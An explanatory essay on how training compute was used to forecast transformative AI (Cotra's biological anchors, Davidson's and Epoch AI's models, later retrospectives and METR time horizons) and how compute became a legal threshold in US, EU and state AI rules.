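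Carey took $20 billion as the most a private company could spend on one run, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google at the time. The trend would reach that limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. A US government willing to spend 1 percent of GDP, or $200 billion, could keep up for 5 to 6 years. Special chips that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add another 3 or 4 years, so he concluded that the trend could last about 10 years at most.

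Lohn and Musser made a similar calculation in January 2022 for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, using Google's rental prices. If their version of the trend continued, the cost of a single run would match that of the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion fusion laboratory, by October 2022. It would pass the cost of the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson in May 2023, a year of Apollo-scale spending ($450 billion) in October 2024, and the whole US GDP by June 2026. Falling prices would delay the last date only slightly, to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

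The forecasters found that chips would run out slightly sooner than money. If training compute kept growing at the same rate, training one model at the end of 2025 would take every AI chip in every data centre for three years. They expected the trend to break within two or three years, and suspected that it already had, since GPT-3 had used less compute than the trend predicted.

The cost trend had broken long before anyone reached a spending limit. Carey had projected that training costs would reach his $20 billion limit for private companies between early 2022 and early 2023. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a final training run that cost an estimated $40 million, one five-hundredth of that limit. By July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, Lohn and Musser's trend line was well past $450 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took 246 million chip-hours, or about $500 million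 at $2 an hour. The affordability forecasts gave correct upper limits, but they couldn't predict when growth would slow, because something other than total wealth was holding it back.

Lohn and Musser concluded that further progress would depend more on better algorithms and that policymakers should worry less about outspending rivals on compute. This conclusion was premature, because training compute kept growing by a factor of 4 to 5 each year.

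The growth rate that Cottier and colleagues found in spending has done better as a forecast. At that rate, costs would rise from GPT-4's $40 million to about $300 million by July 2025 and $1 billion by the start of 2027. The $500 million estimate for Grok 4 is based on rental prices, which usually give about twice the cost that the method used for GPT-4 does, so the comparable figure is about $250 million.

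Total spending on computing has passed what the early forecasters thought possible for a single run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Investment in AI across the industry is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that expanding computing capacity any faster would require dramatic economic changes. The limit on spending is therefore a more pressing question now than it was in 2018.

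### Revenue as another measure

Forecasters now also follow what AI companies earn. Epoch AI's data on AI companies includes revenue and funding as well as staff and compute. Revenue is an output indicator because it measures what customers will pay for the systems. Researchers can also use it to check other figures. When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute spending for 2024, it noted that revenue of about $3.7 billion and heavy reported losses were consistent with a compute bill of around $6 billion.

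Companies have reasons to disclose revenue that don't apply to FLOP counts, since they need to persuade investors and listed companies must publish accounts. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and how well a company sells its products, so a company could double its sales without improving its model.

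## How timeline models turned compute into dates

Carey, and later Lohn and Musser, asked when the largest training runs would become unaffordable. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, instead estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She then worked out when a developer could pay for that compute. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), became the best-known AI forecast of its time.

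### Why Cotra chose compute

Cotra asked in which year a project might be able to obtain enough compute to train one model that would be transformative when run in many copies. This is a narrower question than when transformative AI will arrive. In a 2022 guide to her report, Epoch AI set out the case for treating compute as the bottleneck. Many of the neural network designs that succeeded in the 2010s were decades old and only became competitive once researchers had faster machines. Training compute had grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while efficiency at a fixed task had grown 44-fold since 2012. Scaling laws suggested that more compute would bring predictable gains, and compute was also the easiest input to measure.

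The 44-fold figure comes from Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition and turned out to be a poor guide to progress in language models. It made compute look like the main driver of progress and led to Cotra's largest error.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, listed the assumption about compute among the report's weak points. A developer also has to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way for the model to attempt the important tasks an enormous number of times. Karnofsky wrote in *Forecasting transformative AI* that this last step might be prohibitively difficult.

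### Six guesses at the requirement

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra used the human brain as a comparison, since it shows that general intelligence is possible. She asked how much compute had gone into producing a brain. The answer depends on what counts as the brain's training, so she considered six hypotheses, which she called biological anchors. All six assume the machine-learning methods of 2020.

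Three of the hypotheses concern neural networks and use one formula:

training compute = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second, which for a language model is three or four words. H is the effective horizon length, P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the model. Cotra set α at about 0.8, based largely on the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues.

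She estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and multiplied by ten because she expected human designs to be less efficient than natural ones, which makes F about 10¹⁶. She used the ratio of operations to parameters in existing networks to estimate that such a model would have around 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

The effective horizon length is roughly how much experience a model must process before its developer can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. The developer knows almost immediately when the task is predicting the next word, but when the task is learning a new skill over several months, each example takes months of subjective time. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and thought that anything from a second to several years was plausible. A model that answers customer service calls probably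 needs only a short horizon, since most of its training would go into producing sensible English. But a model that changes the world might need to learn new skills quickly, an ability that evolution selected for over whole generations.

The other hypotheses bypass some or all of this formula.

- Human lifetime: a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 32 years, or a billion seconds, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold, partly because models need far more data than people do. GPT-3's training text would take a person roughly a hundred lifetimes to read.
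- Genome: the model runs on as much compute as in the neural network hypotheses but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Each example lasts years.
- Evolution: the requirement equals all the computation in animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra assumed an average of 10²¹ creatures alive at a time, each with the brainpower of a nematode worm (10⁴ FLOP per second), over 10¹⁶ seconds. The product is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

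| Hypothesis | Effective horizon | Median requirement (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Not used | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 1 to 32 years | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | Not used | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
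| None of them is enough | – | More than evolution | 10% |

The medians come from Epoch AI's guide and the weights from Cotra's report. The weights are her judgement, which she defended with whatever evidence she could find. She doubted the genome hypothesis, for example, because it implies that a model able to learn new video games as well as a person would have cost only $2.25 million to train in 2020, and nobody had built one. A mouse has about as many genes as a human, so under the hypothesis the model would need 750 million hour-long examples at 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, or 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP in total.

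She also set the probability of values below about 10²³ FLOP to zero in every distribution and reduced the probability of values from there up to 10²⁷. DeepMind had used about 10²³ FLOP for AlphaStar, and she reasoned that if that much compute were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model. The change removed about 30 percent of the lifetime hypothesis's probability.

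Cotra gave a 90 percent probability that evolution's total compute would be enough, and her reason is one of the stronger arguments in the report. By her estimates, AlphaStar's whole training run used less compute than one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could play StarCraft. Existing methods were therefore already far more efficient than natural selection at producing some of the abilities animals have.

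### From a requirement to a year

Three trends determine when a developer can afford to meet a given compute requirement. The first is algorithmic progress, which lowers the requirement itself. In Hernandez and Brown's study, the compute needed halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving, every two to three years, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. She wrote that she had "done very little research" on this input and had spent less time on it than on any other.

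The second trend is the price of compute, which she expected to halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. The third is spending, which she expected to rise rapidly until 2025 and then double every two years until one training run cost 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP.

A simplified calculation for the medium-horizon hypothesis shows how these fit together.

1. The requirement is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 methods.
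2. Cotra's price for the video-game model implies about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020. Two halvings of the price make that 4.8 × 10¹⁷ in 2025.
3. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on one run in 2025. That buys 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
4. If algorithms also improve twofold every 2.5 years, the run is worth four times as much in 2020 terms, or 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is its effective compute.
5. The requirement is about 16 million times larger, which is 24 doublings.
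6. Spending adds half a doubling a year, and prices and algorithms add 0.4 each. At 1.3 doublings a year, 24 doublings take a little over 18 years, so the date is 2043. Spending would reach 1 percent of US GDP, about $400 billion, around 2042, which pushes the date back to about 2044.

The same calculation gives 2037 for the short horizon and 2054 for the long one. The two compute requirements differ by a factor of 100,000, but the dates differ by only 17 years. This version omits Cotra's caps on how far algorithms could improve under each hypothesis, so her own dates would be somewhat later.

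### The result and the 2022 update

Cotra's full model repeats this calculation across all the distributions and adds up the probabilities. It gives an 8 percent chance that the compute is affordable by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. The median is 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The total can't exceed 90 percent because the model includes a 10 percent chance that none of the anchors is enough, and assumes that in that case transformative AI won't arrive this century. Cotra thought the model overstated the chances in the next few years, when unforeseen obstacles could get in the way, and understated them in the long run, when researchers would probably have found other routes.

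Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI ten years earlier, to about 2040. She gave a probability of 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. She now thought that a less capable system could be transformative and that short-horizon training might be enough to produce it. AI had also advanced faster than she expected. Regulation, the size of the investment needed and the difficulty of turning capabilities into economic effects partly offset these changes. More of the shift came from changed judgements than from new measurements of compute.

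### Models with feedback and without brains

In Cotra's model, AI plays no part in its own development before the transformative model arrives. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, dropped this assumption in a 2023 model in which AI gradually takes over economic tasks as effective compute grows. By his central estimates, effective compute must grow a hundredfold to get from a system that can do 1 percent of tasks to one that can do 20 percent, and another ten-thousandfold to reach one that can do all of them.

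In Davidson's original version, effective compute grew by about 2.5 times a year, so the last stage would take about ten years without feedback. Two kinds of feedback shorten it. Systems that can do part of the work of designing chips and algorithms speed up both, and systems that earn money attract more investment. His model projected full automation of the economy at around 2040. Most of the growth in capability comes at the end, because the feedback is weak while AI can do only a small share of research.

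Epoch AI's Direct Approach, released as an interactive model in May 2023, uses scaling laws instead of the brain to estimate the training compute required. It assumes that if nobody can tell a model's writing from a person's over a text as long as a scientific paper, the model could do the work of writing that paper. The scaling law predicts how far a model's predictions remain from perfect for a given amount of compute, and this gap determines how much text a judge needs to tell the model's writing from a person's.

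Under the corrected formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, a model trained with 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP has a loss 0.069 above the floor, so an ideal judge would reach ten-to-one odds that a machine wrote the text after about 33 tokens, or a couple of sentences. Fooling that judge for 10,000 tokens would require a gap 300 times smaller. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the gap by about a third, so this would take 14 tenfold increases, or around 6 × 10³⁹ FLOP, which is close to the evolution anchor. Epoch AI's model allows for people being worse judges than this. If a person needs 30 times as much text as the ideal judge, the requirement falls to about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, near the short-horizon anchor.

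The Direct Approach replaced a guess about brains with a guess about how well readers can tell machine text from human text, and this second guess can change the compute estimate by eight orders of magnitude. The method also extrapolates a scaling law far beyond the training runs behind it. Its compute requirement is better understood as an upper limit, since a system could transform the economy even if readers could still tell its text from a human's. With Epoch AI's default inputs, which extend past trends, the model gave a 70 percent chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median of 2036. Epoch AI presented these figures as what the trends imply, not as its staff's overall view.

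### What the critics said

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that a brain and an AI system use computation so differently that the amount one needs can't be used to estimate the amount the other needs. He also argued that researchers who understand a problem better can solve it with far less compute, and that those who don't understand it may fail with any amount. The blogger Scott Alexander retold the dispute as a dialogue in *Biological Anchors*, published on Astral Codex Ten. His version of Yudkowsky complains that people keep publishing such estimates, always put human-level AI about thirty years away, and will still do so two years before it arrives. His version of Cotra's side replies that the same method, applied in earlier years, would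 also have pointed to about 2050.

Moravec's record partly supports the complaint, since his brain-based date slipped by more than forty years. But the slip came mainly from his assumptions about price, whereas Cotra modelled spending explicitly.

Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of Yudkowsky's criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra's report doesn't make. Cotra had asked when developers could afford to build transformative AI by training a brain-sized model with 2020 methods, not claimed that they would build it that way. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific weaknesses that critics had pointed out. He still found the method useful because, if a crude and wasteful approach becomes affordable by a certain date, a better approach can only bring that date forward.

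An upper limit of 2052 is a good answer to someone who thinks transformative AI is centuries away. It doesn't help much in deciding between 2030 and 2050, which is where Yudkowsky disagreed with Cotra. He expected transformative AI sooner than she did, and offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not altogether seriously. His view is compatible with the limit, but Cotra also gave 2050 as her own median, so the forecast served as an estimate as well as a limit. The limit also holds only if compute is enough. Karnofsky acknowledged the common objection that people reason in ways that no amount of trial-and-error training will reproduce. He replied that the forecast would be too early only if researchers couldn't make the missing breakthroughs in several decades, and that more money and talent were arriving all the time. He suspected the forecast was too late, if anything.

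The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist made a different objection, that the model's complexity hid a simple bet on Moore's law. If computing keeps getting cheaper, any compute requirement eventually becomes affordable, even one based on the evolution of all animal life. Nostalgebraist also noted in passing that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found the model overconfident because it treated the price trend and the rate of algorithmic progress as fixed numbers instead of distributions.

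### The same model with superforecasters' numbers

From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) and 89 experts made predictions in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Three of the questions matched inputs to Cotra's model: the price of computing, the amount spent on the largest AI experiment, and how much more efficient training on ImageNet would become relative to AlexNet.

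Rose Hadshar and the institute put the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's spreadsheet and left her estimates of the compute requirement unchanged. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that the median date moved to about 2090, with a 35 percent chance of affording the necessary compute by 2070 and a 60 percent chance by 2100. Changing the growth rates therefore delayed the date by forty years, more than twice the difference between Cotra's short and long horizons.

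Hadshar found that some of the superforecasters' inputs were already wrong by 2023, judging by Epoch AI's estimates of prices and spending, even though they had made their predictions later than Cotra and for a nearer date. Their efficiency forecast may have failed because the question asked about the same narrow image task that had misled Cotra.

The superforecasters didn't believe the model's output either. In the main tournament, they gave a median chance of 2.75 percent that world economic growth would exceed 15 percent in some year before 2100, while the experts gave 19 percent. Transformative AI, as Cotra conceives it, would raise growth from about 3 percent a year to about 30. So people who supplied numbers to her model rejected its central premise, that enough compute would probably lead to such growth.

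### The forecast against the record

Scott Alexander revisited the report in February 2026. His Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concluded that Cotra had been right about most of what her critics disputed but wrong about the date. Spending had risen and the price of compute had fallen roughly as she forecast. Compute had grown a little faster than she forecast because training runs had become longer, which she had not accounted for. But algorithms had improved by a factor of about 3 a year, while she had expected about 1.3.

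The error compounds quickly. Growth of 3 times a year comes to 243-fold over the five years to 2025, while Cotra's rate gives fourfold. The run in the calculation above would therefore have been worth 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms instead of 1.9 × 10²⁷. The calculation got the run's physical size almost exactly right, since Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Assumptions from 2025 | Yearly growth in effective compute | Date for the medium-horizon requirement |
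|---|---|---|
| Cotra's trends | 2.5 times | About 2044 |
| Cotra's trends, but algorithms improve 3 times a year from 2020 | 5.6 times | About 2032 |
| All of Epoch AI's measured trends | 10.7 times | About 2030 |

The requirement is the same in every row. Correcting the input for algorithms moves the date by twelve years, and correcting the others moves it by about two more. This supports Alexander's claim that the mistake about algorithms was enough to spoil the forecast. He also thought Cotra could have found the mistake with a more formal test of how sensitive the result was to each input. She had published tools for changing the inputs by hand, but her range gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those forecasters now consider likely.

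Alexander cites a similar exercise on Davidson's model. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's trends and his own estimate of present automation into it, which moved full automation from 2040 to 2030. Faster growth alone moved it only to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from Crox's estimate that the systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, which cut the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. That estimate was a judgement with little evidence behind it, and it moved the date about as much as all the measured trends did.

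The retrospectives test the growth rates but can't yet test the compute requirement, because nobody has trained a transformative model. The corrected model's date of 2030 agrees with other current forecasts, but those could also be wrong. Only the human lifetime anchor can be checked so far. On the corrected figures, developers passed its median of 10²⁸ FLOP around 2024 without producing anything like a second Industrial Revolution, though Cotra had given this anchor a weight of only 5 percent. Developers would reach the next anchor, the short-horizon one, around 2028 if growth continued at Epoch AI's rates. All of these dates depend on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, the 2024 study behind the threefold figure, gives a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 14 months for the halving time, so the yearly gain could be from about 1.8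 to 5.3 times.

Cotra's report used an exponent of 0.8, which made training data grow more slowly than model size, but Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow in proportion. If data grows that way from GPT-3 onward, a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would need about four times as many examples as her formula gives, which would push the forecast dates back by a year or two.

Alexander also argues that METR's time horizons rule out the short-horizon anchor, since models can already do tasks that take people hours and yet aren't transformative. But Cotra's horizon is how much experience it takes to judge a change during training, while METR's is the length of task a trained model can finish. A model trained mostly on short examples might complete long tasks, and in 2022 Cotra came to think this more likely. So a long METR horizon is little evidence about which of her neural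 network hypotheses is right.

Yudkowsky's record is also mixed. He expected a new approach to AI to overturn the calculation, but Alexander thinks none has appeared, and counts the reasoning models of 2024 as a change within the existing trend. Yudkowsky also argued that the date would be earlier than Cotra's, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because people would find something better in the intervening decades. If the forecasts of around 2030 hold, the first of those possibilities will have come true.

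### Forecasting from time horizons

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, instead tracks METR's time horizons, how much AI speeds up programmers, and the revenue of AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had earlier changed the inputs he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet and arrived at a median of about 2030.

Cotra's method compared current training compute, which was easy to measure, with a guess at the compute required, which ranged over thirteen orders of magnitude. Time horizons put the current level and the target in the same unit, the length of a task. Alexander reports the team's view that AI would begin seriously accelerating its own development at a horizon of a few weeks to a few months. METR measured a horizon of 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview. Starting from 16 hours, a month of work (about 167 hours) is 3.4 doublings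 away and three months is about five. Those would take 10 and 15 months at METR's doubling time of 89 days since 2024, or 22 and 32 months at the longer-run doubling time of 196 days.

The arithmetic is as simple as Cotra's, but the answers span less than two years instead of several decades. They still depend on a guess about the required horizon, which may be much longer on METR's scale because models do less well on real work than on METR's tasks. The forecasters also gave considerable weight to the possibility that each doubling will take less time than the last, which a straight line on a logarithmic chart can't show.

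Coding speed-up matters in these models because of the feedback loop that Davidson introduced. If AI makes researchers twice as productive at programming, better algorithms arrive sooner, and the time horizon lengthens faster. Forecasters can't determine from a FLOP count whether this has started, but they might be able to by measuring programmers at work. They use revenue to check whether the abilities that appear on tests are worth paying for.

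The AI Futures model still uses effective compute to explain why horizons lengthen, and estimates that it rose 10,000-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If spending or chip supply grew more slowly, algorithms would improve more slowly too, because researchers need compute to test them, and the horizon trend would slow. Forecasters now assess the current state of AI from its results and use compute to judge how long the trend can last.

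Cotra, who now works at METR, has also switched to time horizons, which she used in January 2026 to forecast the year's progress in software engineering. A month later, she wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that those forecasts already felt much too conservative. A forecast in hours of human work can prove wrong within weeks, while the main error in her 2020 forecast took years to show.

### What the expert surveys asked

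The forecasters who preferred compute were a fairly small group. Cotra, Davidson and Karnofsky all worked at Open Philanthropy, and Epoch AI compiled the data and developed the Direct Approach. Cotra's report grew out of discussions with two of the foundation's technical advisers, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Amodei had co-written OpenAI's *AI and compute* two years earlier.

Surveys of AI researchers did not explicitly account for compute. One, revisited in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, listed 32 milestones, such as translating as well as a fluent amateur. It asked experts for the year by which each milestone had a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of being reached, and for the chance of reaching it within ten and twenty years. Respondents could consider compute, but no question required them to.

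Epoch AI later set several kinds of forecast side by side.

| Forecast | Basis | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | Compute | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | How long people have tried to build such AI without success | 6% | 11% | 20% | After 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | Judgement of AI researchers | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 |
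| Metaculus | Judgement of forecasters on a public website | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 |
| Samotsvety | Judgement of a forecasting team | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 |

The survey of researchers gave an estimate within seven years of Cotra's median without counting operations. These forecasts don't all define the event in the same way, so the gaps between them are only approximate. Still, the two forecasts based on the judgement of experienced forecasters had the earliest medians, about a decade before the compute model's, and later developments have moved the compute model's median closer to theirs.

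## How compute became a legal threshold

Since 2023, governments have asked companies for FLOP counts. Officials in Washington and Brussels, and later legislators in California and New York, used training compute, the quantity forecasters were plotting, to decide which models their rules should cover. Unlike an indicator that forecasters can drop when it stops working, a compute threshold in a statute stays until someone amends it. Until then, companies have to calculate their training compute and regulators have to be able to check it.

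| Rule | Training compute | What follows above that level | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Company reports training plans, security measures and test results to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to notify, test and reduce risks | In force; duties apply since August 2025 |
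| European Commission guidelines (July 2025) | More than 10²³ FLOP | Model normally counts as "general-purpose" | In use |
| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Developer publishes safety information; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed December 2025, since amended) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Similar duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

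### The American order

President Biden's order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company developing a potential "dual-use foundation model", broadly a large general model that could threaten national security. The company had to report its training plans, how it protected the model's parameters, and the results of tests for dangers such as help with making biological weapons.

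Commerce was supposed to define which models this covered. Until it did, the placeholder figures of 10²⁶ and 10²³ applied. They were still in place when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, 2025).

The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second. Such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days at full speed, or in about a month at a realistic 40 percent. But the order didn't specify the precision of the operations. An Nvidia H100 does twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the threshold could mean 50,000 chips at 8-bit precision or 100,000 at 16-bit.

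When Biden signed the order, 10²⁶ was well above any known training run. Heim and Koessler reported that no model had officially reached it by July 2024. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's database to pass it. It was released in February 2025, a few weeks after the order ended. Companies also had to report planned training, so xAI may have had to report Grok 3 to the government while the order was in force.

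### Europe's presumption

The AI Act puts the heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, these are models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or whose impact is equivalent. Since capability is hard to define in law, the article also presumes that a model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. A developer can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ as posing systemic risk, using criteria in an annex to the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, these include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the dataset and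 the kinds of input and output. The number of users is also a criterion.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware (Hannes Snellman, *Chapter V*).

The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, define training compute more broadly than researchers usually do. They cover all compute meant to improve the model before release, including compute for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Heim and Koessler recommended counting pretraining alone, because the scaling laws describe pretraining and because fine-tuning added so little compute. The European definition has held up better, because some developers now use a lot of compute for post-training.

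### What the Commission counts

The European Commission filled in the details on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply, in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). An annex gives two ways to estimate compute, one from the hardware and one from the model's architecture. These are essentially the methods Amodei and Hernandez used for AlexNet in 2018.

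The guidelines also set a lower threshold, under which a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. GPT-3 would qualify, and so would a model as small as Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. A working paper earlier that year had proposed 10²², according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions. The 10²³ threshold is only indicative. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) points out that a model below it can still count if it is general enough, and that one above it, such as a weather model, may not.

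Companies often adapt models that someone else trained, so the Commission also set a compute threshold for when the adapter becomes responsible for the adapted model. A company takes on the legal duties of a provider if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. For GPT-4, a third would be about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twenty times the compute used to train GPT-3.

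Few companies will adapt a model on that scale. Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind estimate that even the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1, took only about a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model. An outside company doing the same work would have stayed below the threshold.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

One reason the recitals give for using compute is that training a large model takes so much planning that a developer should know before training finishes that the model will pass the threshold, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. The Commission also wanted a figure that companies could work out for themselves. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* quotes its guidelines, which call compute "straightforward for providers to estimate". Regulators can also compare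 compute across companies, which is difficult with benchmark scores that each company has obtained in its own way.

Heim and Koessler add that outsiders can check training compute after training ends. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can confirm a total without seeing the customer's data or model design.

Heim and Koessler also argue that a compute threshold spares small developers. They estimate that a training run of 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million in 2024, more than most universities and start-ups can spend on one model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) likewise says that only a handful of companies made models with systemic risk at the time. But this protection weakens as compute gets cheaper. If operations per dollar double every 2.1 years, the rate Heim and Koessler cite, the same run will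 cost about $1 million by 2030.

The case also depends on compute tracking risk. Heim and Koessler support that link with evidence forecasters had already used, including the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues and of Hoffmann and colleagues, and Sutton's essay. But regulators need to predict harm as well as capability. Compute is an imperfect guide to capability, and harm also depends on who uses a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

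### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, thought compute was too crude a proxy for risk to use without changes. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, so any fixed threshold will soon be set at the wrong level.

Her evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best score by a model with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. But Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, so by the rule of six Falcon took only about five times as much compute. Falcon's loss still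 supports Hooker, but comparing parameters overstates the gap in compute, which is what the laws count.

She also found that no government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. The harms that researchers had linked to scale, such as toxic text and the leaking of memorised private data, already appeared in much smaller models, so the thresholds were precautions against dangers that nobody had yet observed.

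Her strongest examples concern the 10²³ threshold for biology in Biden's order. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded it sixfold without seeming to pose a different kind of risk from its predecessors. The threshold also applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, so a developer could keep such data below half of the total and face the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher. Heim and Koessler were also unsure that a threshold made sense in biology. Scaling laws are less well established there, and specialised tools need about a hundred times less compute, so a threshold would cover many more developers.

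Some of her other complaints about measurement are easier to answer. She asked whether the count for a mixture-of-experts model should include every expert or only the active ones. If the law counts the operations that the chips perform, it should include only the active ones.

Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

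### A filter for closer study

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged what the thresholds are for. They argued that a threshold should pick out models that deserve a closer look, and that the developer's obligations should then depend on tests of the model itself. Regulators in other fields work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it assesses a site in detail, and EU law requires online platforms to assess their risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU.

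This answers much of the objection. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some paperwork and testing, and in Europe can contest the label. The answer is weaker for dangerous models that the filter misses, because nobody then has to examine them.

DeepSeek's R1 is an example. Its base model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and reinforcement learning at a fifth of that brings the total to about 4 × 10²⁴, less than half the European threshold. OpenAI's comparable o1 is probably above it. The Commission can designate a model like R1 anyway. Biden's order did not let Commerce single out one model in this way, though the department could have redefined the whole category.

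Both sides agree that the thresholds have to change, but not obviously in which direction. If the EU wanted to keep covering models as capable as those its threshold would have covered in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and methods improve threefold a year, it should by now have cut the figure to about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than GPT-3 took. If it wanted to cover only the leading models, it would have to raise the figure. The current threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is half of what GPT-4 took, and half of the largest known run, Grok 4's, is 2.5 × 10²⁶. The two aims lead to thresholds more than a thousand times apart. Article 51 fits the second aim better, since it defines the category by comparison with the most advanced models, and Heim and Koessler read it that way.

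### How many models have crossed the line

The number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP has grown quickly. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one that its developer had officially reported and a few that outsiders had estimated. A year later, Epoch AI listed 33 models from twelve developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had made 19 of them. Six of the 33 have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵, so a modest error could put them below the threshold. The list counts each large training run once and leaves out later variants, which a regulator might count separately.

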